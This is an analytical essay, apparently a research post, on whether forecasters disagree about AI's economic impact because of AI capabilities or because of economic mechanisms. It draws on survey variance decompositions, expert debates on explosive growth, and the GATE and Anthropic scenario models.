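The calculation could therefore hardly have attributed most of the disagreement to capability once the economists had said that rapid progress would change growth so little. The result is still informative, because they could have predicted a larger change. But the survey's main finding is the small gap in predicted growth, and the 0.3 percent follows from it.

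The capability share is also very sensitive to the gap because the formula squares it. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add 2 points of growth instead of 1, capability disagreement would have been four times as large. With everything else unchanged, it would have equalled mechanism disagreement at a gap of about 7 points. The chart of past growth beside each question may have anchored the conditional forecasts and so narrowed the gap. But to change the conclusion, it would have had to narrow the gap from about 7 points to 1, which seems far too large an effect to expect from a chart.

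Some economists do expect a gap that large. Korinek and colleagues find that AI adds less than half a point to growth by 2030 in the mildest of their three scenarios, while growth reaches 15 percent a year in the most extreme, a gap of more than 12 points. If the surveyed economists had accepted a gap like this, and their probabilities and mechanism disagreement had stayed the same, capability disagreement would have been two or three times as large as mechanism disagreement. The comparison is rough because the extreme scenario has AI actually performing almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, which depends on how much AI is used as well as what it can do.

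In a simpler check that does not depend on bell curves or merged scenarios, Karger and colleagues divided the economists into those who gave rapid progress an above-median probability and the rest. The first group's median unconditional forecast for growth to 2030 is 2.6 percent and the second group's is 2.2 percent, but individual forecasts overlap heavily. When the economists assume rapid progress, the medians are 3.3 percent for the first group and 3.5 percent for the second. So the economists who think rapid progress is more likely do not expect higher growth from it by 2030. They do expect higher growth from it by 2050, with a median of 4.0 percent against the second group's 3.3 percent.

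The survey's probabilities are probably too low for late 2026, but raising them would not make capability disagreement a large part of the variance. Suppose the average probability of rapid progress rose to 50 percent and the conditional forecasts stayed the same. Capability disagreement could then account for at most about 8 percent of the variance, even if every economist was certain that rapid progress would or would not happen. Mechanism disagreement would rise to about 20 percent, because the rapid scenario, where the economists differ most, would get more weight.

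### Disagreement that may have little to do with AI

The formula's measure of mechanism disagreement includes every reason two people might expect different growth in the same scenario. Some of these reasons may be unrelated to AI, such as different views about immigration, trade wars or the aging population.

Of the 16.1 percent for growth to 2030, 10.5 points come from the merged scenario of slow or moderate progress, and the other 5.6 come from the rapid scenario. Much of the 10.5 may be ordinary disagreement about the economy. Some of it could still be about AI's effects, because AI in the moderate scenario can do almost any five-day freelance software job, and economists can reasonably disagree about how that would affect growth.

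The published figures allow a rough correction. The standard deviation of the economists' expected growth rates is about 0.5 points in the merged scenario and about 1 point in the rapid scenario. Suppose that all their disagreement in the merged scenario is about ordinary economics, and that they disagree about ordinary economics by the same amount in the rapid scenario. Removing this disagreement from both scenarios leaves about 4 percent of the variance as disagreement about the effects of rapid AI progress. That is about a quarter of the published 16.1 percent, but more than ten times the capability share.

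The same correction matters even more for labor force participation in 2050. Of the 39.7 percent share, 32.2 percentage points come from disagreement about participation under slow or moderate progress. Without rapid progress, the economists' expected participation rates have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and rapid progress raises this only to about 5. Different beliefs about retirement and birth rates over 25 years can easily produce differences of that size. Removing this ordinary disagreement leaves about 3 percent of the variance, compared with 0.2 percent for disagreement about capability.

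Researchers with the individual answers could do this better. For each economist, they could subtract the growth forecast for slow AI progress from the one for rapid progress. An economist who is pessimistic about demographics would presumably forecast lower growth in both scenarios, so the subtraction would remove most of the effect of that pessimism and leave the effect the economist expects from faster AI progress. The spread of these differences would more directly measure disagreement about AI's economic effects.

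### Merged scenarios, capped growth and dropped answers

Merging slow and moderate progress hides some capability disagreement. If one economist is nearly sure of slow progress, another is nearly sure of moderate progress, and both rule out rapid progress, the formula gives a capability disagreement of zero. Any difference in the growth they expect then counts as mechanism disagreement.

The medians for the separate scenarios give an idea of how much this matters. Take one economist whose probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress are 60, 33 and 7 percent, and another whose probabilities are 17, 63 and 20 percent. These are close to the quartiles of the economists' answers. If both used the economists' median growth forecasts of 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent, their overall forecasts would be:

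0.60 × 2.0 + 0.33 × 2.6 + 0.07 × 3.3 = 2.29

0.17 × 2.0 + 0.63 × 2.6 + 0.20 × 3.3 = 2.64

A difference of 0.35 points between the quartiles implies that capability disagreement is about 3 percent of the variance. This is ten times the published share, and probably an overestimate, because the economists who give slow progress the highest probability do not always give rapid progress the lowest. Mechanism disagreement would fall by a similar amount, to about 13 percent, which would make it about 4 times as large as capability disagreement instead of 50 times. If much of the 13 percent is ordinary disagreement about the economy, the two shares could be fairly close.

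The researchers also treated growth forecasts above 10 percent as 10 percent, to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the variance. Some experts forecast growth well above this cap. The cap probably favors Cunningham, even though it removes the most dramatic forecasts. Suppose nine out of ten people expect 3 percent growth with rapid progress, one expects 30 percent, and all of them expect 2 percent without it. Capping the 30 at 10 cuts the variance of their rapid forecasts to about a fifteenth of its original size, but the squared gap between the pooled means only to about a fifth. In this example, the cap therefore shrinks mechanism disagreement more than disagreement about capabilities.

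Dropped answers may have more effect on capability's estimated contribution. Karger and colleagues left out an economist's answers when they implied a negative variance for the merged scenario, which is impossible. Suppose someone's three percentiles for growth are 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0 percent, the economists' unconditional medians. The bell curve that fits them has a variance of about 1.4. If the same person gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth with it, the difference between the scenarios alone requires a variance of about 3.1. That is more than the total, so the researchers would have to exclude this person.

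A person can be excluded without having made a mistake. Karger and colleagues note that the fitted curve may be the wrong shape for someone's beliefs. Forecaster B expects growth of either 2 percent or 12 percent, with little chance of anything in between. A bell curve has only one peak, so B's answers could fail this test even though they are coherent.

The people most likely to fail are those who think rapid progress is fairly probable and would matter a great deal, and these beliefs make capability disagreement important. The published variances suggest that the calculation excluded some of these people. They imply that the remaining economists gave rapid progress an average probability of about 13 percent in the calculation for growth to 2030 and 11 percent in the one for 2050, compared with 14 percent for all the economists.

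It is unclear exactly how many answers the researchers dropped. For economists, the main text gives 11 to 21 percent, depending on the outcome and date, but an appendix table gives about 6 to 16 percent, including 7 percent for growth in 2030 and 16 percent for growth in 2050. The researchers dropped up to 42 percent of the general public's answers, so the results for that group are less reliable. An unexplained discrepancy of this size matters little when the ratio is 50 to 1, but it would matter if better methods brought the ratio down to 4 to 1 or less.

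### Capability disagreement inside a single scenario

The 16.1 percent may include some capability disagreement. Two people who suppose rapid progress may picture different AI systems and therefore forecast different growth. The formula would count their capability disagreement as mechanism disagreement. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small.

About a quarter of the economists expect growth of at least 5 percent to 2030 under rapid progress. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 under that scenario is 46.6 percent, compared with 58 percent for the other economists. This gap could arise because the first group believed that firms would adopt AI quickly and replace many workers, but it could also arise because they simply imagined more powerful AI.

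This ambiguity matters most for the 5.6 points of disagreement in the rapid scenario. If half of those points came from different ideas of what AI could do, capability disagreement would rise from 0.3 to 3.1 percent, and disagreement about the economic effects of rapid progress would fall to 2.8 percent. The two would then be about equal, leaving aside the disagreement in the merged scenario.

The same problem is more serious for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. One example is in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by a superforecaster who took part in the survey. In an equivalent survey in February 2026, this person gave slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 3, 48 and 49 percent, and forecast growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. The median superforecaster in the economic survey expected 2.5 percent for the late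 2040s.

If we replace the superforecasters' average probabilities with this person's but keep the superforecasters' median conditional forecasts for 2050, the weighted average rises only from 2.6 to 3.3 percent. Almost all of the 29-point gap remains, and the formula would count it as mechanism disagreement.

The blogger explains the gap differently. They expected AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid, with moderate progress delaying this by only a couple of years. They suspect that many other participants imagined AI progress stopping soon after 2030. If so, much of the gap is disagreement about AI's capabilities in 2040, which the survey did not ask about. For 2030, the blogger finds it plausible that they disagree with the median participant mostly about how fast AI will spread through the economy.

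They also doubt that capability and adoption are separate questions more than ten years ahead. Ordinary models of adoption assume that existing firms must learn to use a new technology, but sufficiently capable AI could start new companies, staff them mostly with AI and drive the old ones out of business. Conditional forecasts can still separate the two questions, but forecasters can't estimate how fast firms would adopt AI until someone specifies how capable it is. Scenarios that end in 2030 can't specify this for 2050, so the 2030 results are much better evidence about mechanisms than the 2050 results.

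### How far the result refutes Cunningham

Cunningham compared economists with AI insiders, but the variance formula measures disagreement within each group. Economists could disagree among themselves mainly about mechanisms, yet differ from AI insiders mainly about capability. Testing his claim requires comparing the two groups, which the two-person rule can do if each group's average probabilities and median forecasts are treated as one person's beliefs.

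For growth in 2050, the economists' weighted average is 2.6 percent and the AI experts' is about 3.7 percent. The two groups give almost the same combined probability to moderate and rapid progress. Their probabilities for rapid progress alone differ by at most about 4 points, because the AI experts' figure is below the general public's 18.1 percent. Disagreement about capabilities therefore accounts for at most about 0.05 points of the 1.1-point gap, and differences in the conditional forecasts account for the other 95 percent or more. Some of those differences may reflect disagreement about AI progress after 2030, but the two groups clearly do not disagree much about progress up to 2030.

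The insiders Cunningham had in mind mostly forecast much faster growth than these AI experts did. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may not include the most extreme beliefs about rapid progress. The blogger would have expected AI experts to forecast five or ten times as much growth for 2050, and suspects that the AI company employees who found time for the survey were those who had seen the least impact from AI. This is speculation, but the response from AI companies was too low to rule it out.

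Moll and Imas provide some evidence about the missing insiders. They see an explosion in AI capabilities but expect growth of only 4 to 5 percent. They contrast this with the views of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has suggested 30 percent or more. These economists and insiders seem to agree about the technology, yet their growth figures differ by 5 percentage points or more. However, two economists cannot represent the profession, and an "explosion in capabilities" is much vaguer than the survey's scenarios.

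The survey refutes one part of Cunningham's argument, at least for the economists who answered. If they agreed with the insiders about AI's economic effects, assuming rapid AI progress should have brought their forecasts close to the insiders'. That assumption raised their median forecast for growth to 2030 by less than a percentage point.

It does not follow that capability is unimportant to the larger dispute. Compare an economist with typical survey answers to an invented insider who is confident about both AI and its effects:

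| | Probability of rapid progress | Growth with it | Growth without it | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 14% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Insider | 80% | 20% | 3% | 16.6% |

If the economist adopted only the insider's probability, the economist's forecast would rise by 0.6 points. Adopting only the insider's growth figures would raise it by 2.9 points. Adopting both would raise it by 14.1 points, so most of the gap comes from the two differences multiplying each other. Averaging the effect of each change over the two orders in which they can be made attributes 42 percent of the gap to capability and 58 percent to mechanisms.

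How much the probability contributes to the disagreement depends on which side changes it. If the insider adopted the economist's probability, the insider's estimate would fall by 11.2 points, closing 80 percent of the gap. The insider could fairly conclude that the disagreement is about AI. But the economist could just as fairly conclude that it is about economics, because adopting the insider's probability would close only 4 percent of the gap.

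## Finding which economic mechanisms people disagree about

Forecasters A and C give rapid AI progress the same chance, but if it happens, A expects 4 percent growth and C expects 12 percent. They therefore disagree about economic mechanisms rather than capabilities, but we can't tell which mechanisms from these forecasts alone. A might think that firms will take decades to adopt AI, that power stations will take too long to build, or that governments will intervene. Any of these beliefs could lead A to forecast 4 percent, and testing each one requires different evidence.

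Most arguments about what capable AI would do to the economy involve six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | How it affects growth from a given level of AI | Who stresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Firms need years to buy AI, retrain staff and reorganise | Most often, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues |
| Tasks AI cannot do | The work left to people limits total output | The economists Matt Clancy and Benjamin Jones |
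| Scarce chips, energy and capital | There is too little equipment to run AI everywhere | Some of the surveyed economists |
| Faster research | AI finds new ideas, which raise output and pay for more AI | Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI |
| Regulation and political reaction | Licences, permits and threatened interests keep AI out | Clancy and Jones |
| New work for people | Displaced workers produce something else | Marc Andreessen and others whom Tawil calls excited |

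The mechanisms overlap. A law that lets only doctors prescribe drugs is regulation, but it also slows adoption and creates a task that AI cannot legally do. Anyone who divides a disagreement by mechanism has to decide where such cases belong.

### The chance of explosive growth

Some researchers have argued about these mechanisms after agreeing to assume very capable AI. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether growth would become "explosive" if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do now. Explosive growth here means at least ten times the average rate of the past century for at least a decade. Output per person grew about 2 percent a year in the 20th century, so the threshold is about 20 percent a year.

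In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, discussed a similar question. Barnett imagined AI that was as good as people at everything and cheap to run. Erdil and Besiroglu also gave odds in a 2024 paper, and Karger and colleagues report them.

| Forecaster | Growth in question | Probability, given very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clancy | About 20% a year for a decade | 10–20% |
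| Besiroglu | About 20% a year for a decade | 65% |
| Barnett | More than 30% a year | 70–80% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Far above historical rates, by 2100 | About 50% |

The definitions differ, so only Clancy's and Besiroglu's numbers are directly comparable. Besiroglu was less committed to his number than the table suggests. He thought anything from 25 to 75 percent was reasonable.

Barnett's answers show how doubts about economic mechanisms can look like doubts about AI. He expected the necessary capabilities in 10 to 15 years, but 30 percent growth only in about 20 years or slightly more. These are median dates, meaning that he thought each event had a 50 percent chance of happening by then. If he is 75 percent sure that the growth would follow from the capabilities, the chance of the capabilities has to reach 67 percent before the chance of the growth reaches 50 percent (0.67 × 0.75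 = 0.50). Clancy could not give a median date for explosive growth, because he would put its probability at 20 percent at most even if he were certain that the AI would arrive.

Part of the disagreement is about how far to trust economic models. Clancy thinks these models point towards faster growth but cannot support a precise forecast so far outside past experience. Besiroglu replies that growth has accelerated before, after people adopted farming and again when they industrialized, and that several East Asian economies grew by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries.

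Jones had a similar exchange with Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report argued that advanced AI might bring 30 percent annual growth. Davidson noted that growth had risen tenfold before, from 0.3 to 3 percent. Jones objected that this ratio depends on a poorly known figure for the distant past, and that growth has only risen by about 3 percentage points. At 30 percent a year, people would be about 700 times richer after 25 years. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 percent growth in the same way. His answer is a good reason not to rule out 30 percent growth, but it is little help in estimating how likely that growth is.

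### Tasks AI cannot do

Suppose an economy needs two equally important kinds of task, design and construction. AI multiplies the output of design by ten and leaves construction unchanged. The effect on total output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity is 1, total output is the square root of the two outputs multiplied together. If it is 0.5, total output is their harmonic mean:

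elasticity of 1: √(10 × 1) = 3.2

elasticity of 0.5: 2 / (1/10 + 1/1) = 1.8

If the change took ten years, the economy would grow by about 12 percent a year in the first case and 6 percent in the second. Two economists could agree exactly about what AI can do and still forecast annual growth rates that differ by about 6 percentage points.

| Change | Total output, elasticity of 1 | Total output, elasticity of 0.5 |
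|---|---|---|
| AI multiplies design by 10 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| AI multiplies design by 100 | 10 times | 2.0 times |
| AI multiplies design by 10, and all the designers move to construction | 4.5 times | 3.3 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can't quite double unless construction grows, however good AI becomes at design. Someone who accepts this elasticity has little reason to change a growth forecast when AI improves at things it already does well. The last row shows how much new work matters. If the designers can move to construction and double its output, the economy gains much more than it does from a further tenfold improvement in AI.

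Jones's evidence for a low elasticity comes from farming. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Yet farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a few percent, because its products became cheap. In the example, design's share of spending likewise falls from 50 to 9 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, but it stays at 50 percent with an elasticity of 1. Farming is imperfect evidence, since people also spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer.

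Davidson replied that expert advice is scarce, so AI could add a great deal of value before the price of advice fell too far. Everyone could have excellent medical and legal advice, and AI could guide a factory worker through an unfamiliar job. He also noted that some people already consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average. Raising everyone to that level within 18 years would mean growth of about 30 percent a year, even with no new kinds of product. The point about advice seems stronger, because a million-dollar lifestyle includes large houses, travel and other people's time, which are among the hardest things for AI to multiply.

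Clancy applies the argument to innovation, using a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Inventing something takes many different tasks, and none can be skipped. If machines do half of them instantly, the other half still take as long as before, unless the people who did the automated tasks can help with them. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of the tasks every year, which frees 1 percent of the workers for the rest, but each task also becomes 1 percent harder. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2 percent. In this model, growth becomes explosive only if automation speeds up greatly or machines become able to do every task.

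Besiroglu thinks that both are likely, and that growth could be explosive even if AI never did the last quarter of tasks. The formula from the design example can test this. Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of three quarters of all tasks, and everybody moves to the remaining quarter, so that each of those tasks gets four times as many workers. With an elasticity of 0.5:

total output = 1 / (0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1/4) = 16 times

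Growth would then depend on how long the change took. It would be 32 percent a year over ten years, 10 percent over thirty and 3 percent over a century. Growth would reach 20 percent only if the change took about 15 years or less. Besiroglu expected automation to take decades, which on these assumptions would bring very fast but probably not explosive growth. He also counted on gains from faster research, which the calculation leaves out.

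Clancy's main objection is that US growth stayed at around 2 percent while machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand, even though firms always had a strong incentive to automate whatever remained expensive. Besiroglu replies that each earlier machine automated a small part of production and forced firms to redesign the rest, whereas AI that can do anything a person can do could take over many tasks at once with much less reorganisation. Investors can also expand computing power far faster than a population can grow.

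Clancy and Besiroglu disagree partly about capability. They agreed to suppose AI that can do "most or all" human tasks, but the economic effects of AI that can do 75 percent of tasks are very different from those of AI that can do 100 percent. Clancy doubts that robots will be able to do all physical work, while Besiroglu thinks AI will probably be able to do every task eventually. A better question would state the share of tasks that AI can do. It would also separate the tasks that AI can't do from those that people prefer humans to do, such as playing a live concert or deciding a court case, because only disagreement about the second kind is about economic mechanisms.

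### Faster research

Besiroglu's case for explosive growth depends on new ideas. If the number of workers and machines doubles, output should double even with no new inventions. But some of the additional workers will do research, and everyone can use a new idea at the same time, so output more than doubles. In the past this process was slow because human populations grow by a few percent a year at most. If AI can do the work of people, the economy can use its extra output to make more AI workers, which produce more ideas and more output.

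The main objection is that research involves waiting as well as thinking. A drug trial has to last long enough for a disease to progress, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can test it. Jones gives the example of an AI system that needs a larger particle collider to find out which of its theories is right. Besiroglu answers that researchers with a thousand times more thinking power would wait less, because they could test a hundred rocket designs at once, choose more informative experiments and replace some experiments with simulations. Clancy considers this speculative. Measuring how much time AI saves on complete research projects, including the laboratory work, would help settle the question.

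People who expect very fast growth also disagree about how much of it will come from automating research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described a future "country of geniuses in a data center". Erdil and Barnett think this picture is misleading and that most of the gains will come from AI doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. Only a small part of spending goes to researchers, and Erdil argues that automating mathematics alone would do little for technology, because progress depends on many other things.

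One objection is that research is worth far more than researchers are paid, since others can use the resulting ideas for free. Erdil doubts the difference is that large. Barnett adds that even if it is, AI companies would collect little of that value, so they would have no reason to devote most of their computing power to research.

Two people can make the same conditional forecast of 30 percent growth, one expecting it to come from automated research and the other from automated office work. A survey would record no disagreement between them, but they should look for different evidence. Erdil paid more attention to AI companies' revenue than to AI's results in mathematics, and he shortened his timelines partly because revenue had grown faster than he expected.

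Erdil and Barnett disagreed mostly about capability. Barnett expected growth above 5 percent within 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it in about 35, mainly because Erdil saw much slower progress in AI's ability to carry out and adapt plans than in its ability to do mathematics.

### Shortages, rules and politics

Even if AI can do a job, a firm needs chips and electricity to run it. Some surveyed economists expect construction to hold back growth until 2030, since power stations and robots take time to build. Clancy adds that rare materials and training data could also run short. Besiroglu thinks a shortage could matter only if the resource is essential, has no good substitute even with advanced technology, and is so scarce that a huge effort could not increase the supply tenfold. This test is useful for forecasting growth over several decades but less useful for forecasts to 2030, because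 a resource that is plentiful in the ground can still take six years to reach a factory.

Regulation could have a similar effect. In the United States, new drugs need clinical trials, new buildings need planning permission, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Jones emphasizes the political resistance behind such rules. If productivity doubled every two or three years, existing equipment and skills would become worthless just as quickly, and those who stood to lose, such as airlines and pilots, would try to stop it. He also notes that most people live in countries where consumption is at most a fifth of the level in the richest countries, although the same technologies exist. This is strong evidence that capability alone does not make a country rich.

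Davidson replied that AI could do most of the work in a regulated profession while a licensed person approved the result. If some places allowed more than this and prospered, others would copy them. Besiroglu similarly argues that the more AI could add to output, the harder people will try to remove or avoid the rules. He also warns that workers who were no longer needed might lose the political power to defend those rules. Even so, he thinks nobody can be confident about regulation either way.

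Clancy expects many small obstacles to add up, and does not claim that any one of them would prevent explosive growth. As a rough illustration, suppose that society must overcome 20 obstacles to get explosive growth and has a 90 percent chance of overcoming each. The chance of overcoming all of them is 12 percent (0.9^20), which is within Clancy's range. With four obstacles, it is 66 percent, close to Besiroglu's number. The calculation assumes that the obstacles are independent. Besiroglu's argument about incentives implies that they are not, because the prospect of enormous gains would push people to remove all of them at once. So Clancy and Besiroglu could agree about the chance of overcoming each obstacle and still disagree about the chance of overcoming them all.

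### New work for people

New work for displaced workers affects both growth and employment, because they add to output only if they find something useful to do. The surveyed economists gave the most weight to two opposing effects on labor force participation: AI replaces workers, and workers move to other occupations, including new ones. Many expected replacement to dominate at first and new jobs to make up for it later, especially if AI progress is slow or moderate. Others thought people would choose to stop working because AI had made them rich.

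Economists, AI experts and the public disagree more clearly about what kinds of jobs people will have than about total unemployment. In 2025, 46 percent of the US labor force worked in care and service jobs, which include jobs in shops, transport, schools and hospitals. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects that share to be 57 percent in 2050, the median AI expert about 50 percent and the median member of the public 42 percent.

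Evidence from the first years of generative AI is inconclusive. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI, so something other than adoption may have caused at least part of it.

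### The reasons that forecasters wrote down

The survey's respondents explained their forecasts in writing, which should help show which mechanisms they disagree about. Karger and colleagues used a language model to extract the main reasons from these explanations, then corrected the list by hand. A second model tagged each appearance of a reason so that the researchers could compare how often different groups mentioned it.

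When economists explained why a transformative technology would add only modestly to growth, they most often cited slow and uneven adoption, which they compared to that of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also cited shortages of energy, chips and data centers. Other common reasons had little to do with AI, such as trade wars, climate change, an aging population and lower immigration. This suggests that part of the measured disagreement about mechanisms is ordinary disagreement about the economy.

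The other groups gave broadly similar reasons but emphasized different ones. Superforecasters relied most on past growth rates. AI policy researchers mentioned the risk of an investment bubble more than any other group. In explaining their TFP forecasts, superforecasters and employees of AI companies mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists did.

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists with similar views on the chance of rapid progress disagree about how fast AI will spread, whether new jobs will replace lost ones, how long adoption takes to raise productivity, and how governments will respond. That is plausible, but counting how often economists give each reason cannot establish it. If every economist mentions slow adoption, it may explain why they all forecast moderate growth, but not why one forecasts 3 percent and another 6.

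In the published explanations, one economist wrote that the median manufacturing firm took 50 years to switch to electricity, but expected AI to spread faster. Another wrote that earlier technologies took two to four decades to raise productivity, and also expected AI to be faster, because firms can use it through the cloud. Their overall growth forecasts for 2030 were 3.5 and 3 percent. The tags would record the same reason for both economists, although that reason cannot explain much of the difference between their forecasts.

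A rarely mentioned reason can matter more than a common one. An economist who forecast only 1.5 percent growth argued that many uses of ChatGPT involve no sale and so add nothing to measured GDP. The same economist thought that if most of the gains went to the rich, consumers would not buy enough to keep growth high. Neither argument is among the economists' most common themes, and the point about measurement is not among the six mechanisms.

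Explanations can also be rationalisations. Someone who chose 2.5 percent because the chart of past growth showed 2.4 might afterwards justify the number by writing about adoption. The researchers also sorted their published examples by overall forecast, so the differences between high and low forecasters reflect beliefs about capability as well as mechanisms.

### Comparing forecasts of different outcomes

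The numbers that people gave for other outcomes offer a second way to locate their disagreement. Growth in output is roughly growth in labor productivity plus growth in the amount of work people do. Labor productivity in turn grows mainly because TFP rises or because each worker has more equipment. The median forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid progress, in percent a year, divide up like this:

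| | Economists | AI experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in TFP | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Growth from more equipment per worker (labor productivity minus TFP) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Growth in the amount of work (output minus labor productivity) | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Growth in output | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 |

On these figures, the AI experts expect more investment in machines and more work for people than the economists do, but no larger gain in efficiency from AI. Their forecasts of electricity use fit this pattern, with AI using 19.5 percent of US electricity in 2050 against the economists' 15 percent. But the evidence is weak. Medians for different outcomes need not add up, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI experts' median TFP forecast runs from 2.0 to 4.5. The two groups also forecast nearly equal labor force participation, which is hard to reconcile with the difference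 in the amount of work.

Under rapid progress, economists expect people to use generative AI in 62 percent of work hours in 2050, and AI experts expect 60 percent. Adoption, measured this way, therefore cannot explain why the AI experts forecast much faster growth. Superforecasters expect only 33 percent, yet they forecast slightly higher growth than the economists. One reason may be that the measure counts only hours in which a person uses AI, so it leaves out work where AI has replaced the person.

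The same caution applies to data on actual adoption. The respondents' starting point was an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that generative AI assisted between 1.3 and 5.4 percent of US work hours in late 2024. In a 2025 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, 78.5 percent of software developers used AI in their work. The first figure measures how intensively the whole workforce used AI, while the second measures how many people in one occupation used it at all. Neither shows how much output AI use adds.

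### Asking about one obstacle at a time

A more direct method is to ask forecasters what would happen if one obstacle disappeared. Suppose A and C answer as follows:

| Added to the rapid scenario | A's growth forecast | C's growth forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| Firms adopt AI as soon as it pays | 5% | 13% | 8 points |
| Chips and electricity are plentiful | 9% | 12% | 3 points |

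A and C disagree mainly about chips and electricity, which account for 5 of the 8 points between them. They expect adoption to matter the same amount, even though A's written explanation might be mostly about slow adoption. They should therefore argue about how fast companies can build power stations and chip factories, rather than about the history of electric motors.

Researchers also need to ask about removing obstacles in combination. If slow adoption and scarce electricity both hold growth down, removing either one alone might barely raise growth, while removing both might raise it a lot. Researchers who asked only about single obstacles would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Six mechanisms make 15 pairs, which is too many to ask one person about, but each respondent could be given a few chosen at random.

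## Changing one assumption at a time in an economic model

There are too many combinations of obstacles to ask about in a survey, but a computer can work through them in seconds using an economic model with separate settings for AI's capabilities and for the economic mechanisms. A researcher first runs the model with each side's own assumptions, then with the first side's view of AI and the second side's economics, then the reverse. Comparing the mixed runs with the original ones shows how much each belief matters, without either side having to guess what it would think if it changed its mind about one of the questions.

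Epoch AI's GATE and the scenario model by Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute both have online versions that let anyone change the settings.

### Epoch AI's GATE

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates the world economy as a loop:

1. Investors pay for chips, chip factories and data centers, and for research into better hardware and software. The result is *effective compute*, or computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software.
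2. Developers use some of it to train AI, and more training lets AI do more kinds of task. The rest runs the trained systems as "digital workers".
3. Digital workers, people, machines and natural resources together produce the world's output.
4. Investors put part of that output back into AI, and the loop starts again.

An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions, choosing whatever gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

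With the default settings, the model's world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build the model, report that growth may exceed 20 percent once AI can do 30 percent of all tasks, and 30 percent once it can do roughly 50 to 70 percent. They had not expected such fast growth so long before full automation. It happens because computing power can grow much faster than a population, as Besiroglu argued in his debate with Clancy.

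These are some of the settings that users can change:

| Setting | Kind |
|---|---|
| Computing power needed to automate every task | Capability |
| How suddenly automation speeds up as computing power grows | Capability |
| How much hardware and software improve in response to research | Capability |
| How easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another | Economic |
| Extra cost of expanding computing capacity quickly | Economic |
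| Whether displaced workers move to other tasks or stop working | Economic |

The default for the fourth setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. This is close to the 0.5 in the design and construction example, where the tasks AI could not do severely limited output. So GATE's fast growth does not come from assuming that AI's work easily makes up for a shortage of human work.

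Holding capability fixed in GATE is harder than it looks, because investment drives AI progress. If a user makes investors more cautious in one of two runs, the runs will differ in both capability and economics when compared in 2030. It is better to compare them at the point where AI can do the same share of tasks in each, even if that happens in different years.

Potlogea and Ho's results allow a comparison of this kind. They switched on three optional features that slow growth:

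- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks.
- Displaced workers never move to other tasks.

With all three features, the world economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Growth in the default run should be between 20 and 30 percent at that point, so the features cut it roughly in half. Even with them, growth exceeds 30 percent around the time AI can do everything.

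The dates in GATE deserve less trust than this comparison, because the model's planner invests far too much in AI, which makes powerful AI arrive far too early. In the default run, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate data-center project is a $500 billion commitment. Switching on the first two features lowers the planner's investment only to about 15 percent of world output, and Potlogea and Ho are unsure why the gap with actual investment is so large.

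### Anthropic's scenario model

Korinek and colleagues model the US economy up to 2030. AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. It makes some of these workers more productive and replaces others, who must look for jobs elsewhere. The three scenarios have different values for seven inputs:

| Input, with its value in 2030 | Kind | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
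|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | Capability | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work on which people use AI | Economic | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | Mixed | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | Mixed | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | Economic | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a search for work in the other group of occupations (1 = as good as in one's own) | Economic | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
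| Share of missing staff that growing occupations advertise for each month | Economic | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **Result: GDP growth** | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Result: unemployment** | | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work (0.5 × 0.6), or almost half of cognitive work. Without AI, growth would be 2 percent and unemployment 3.8 percent.

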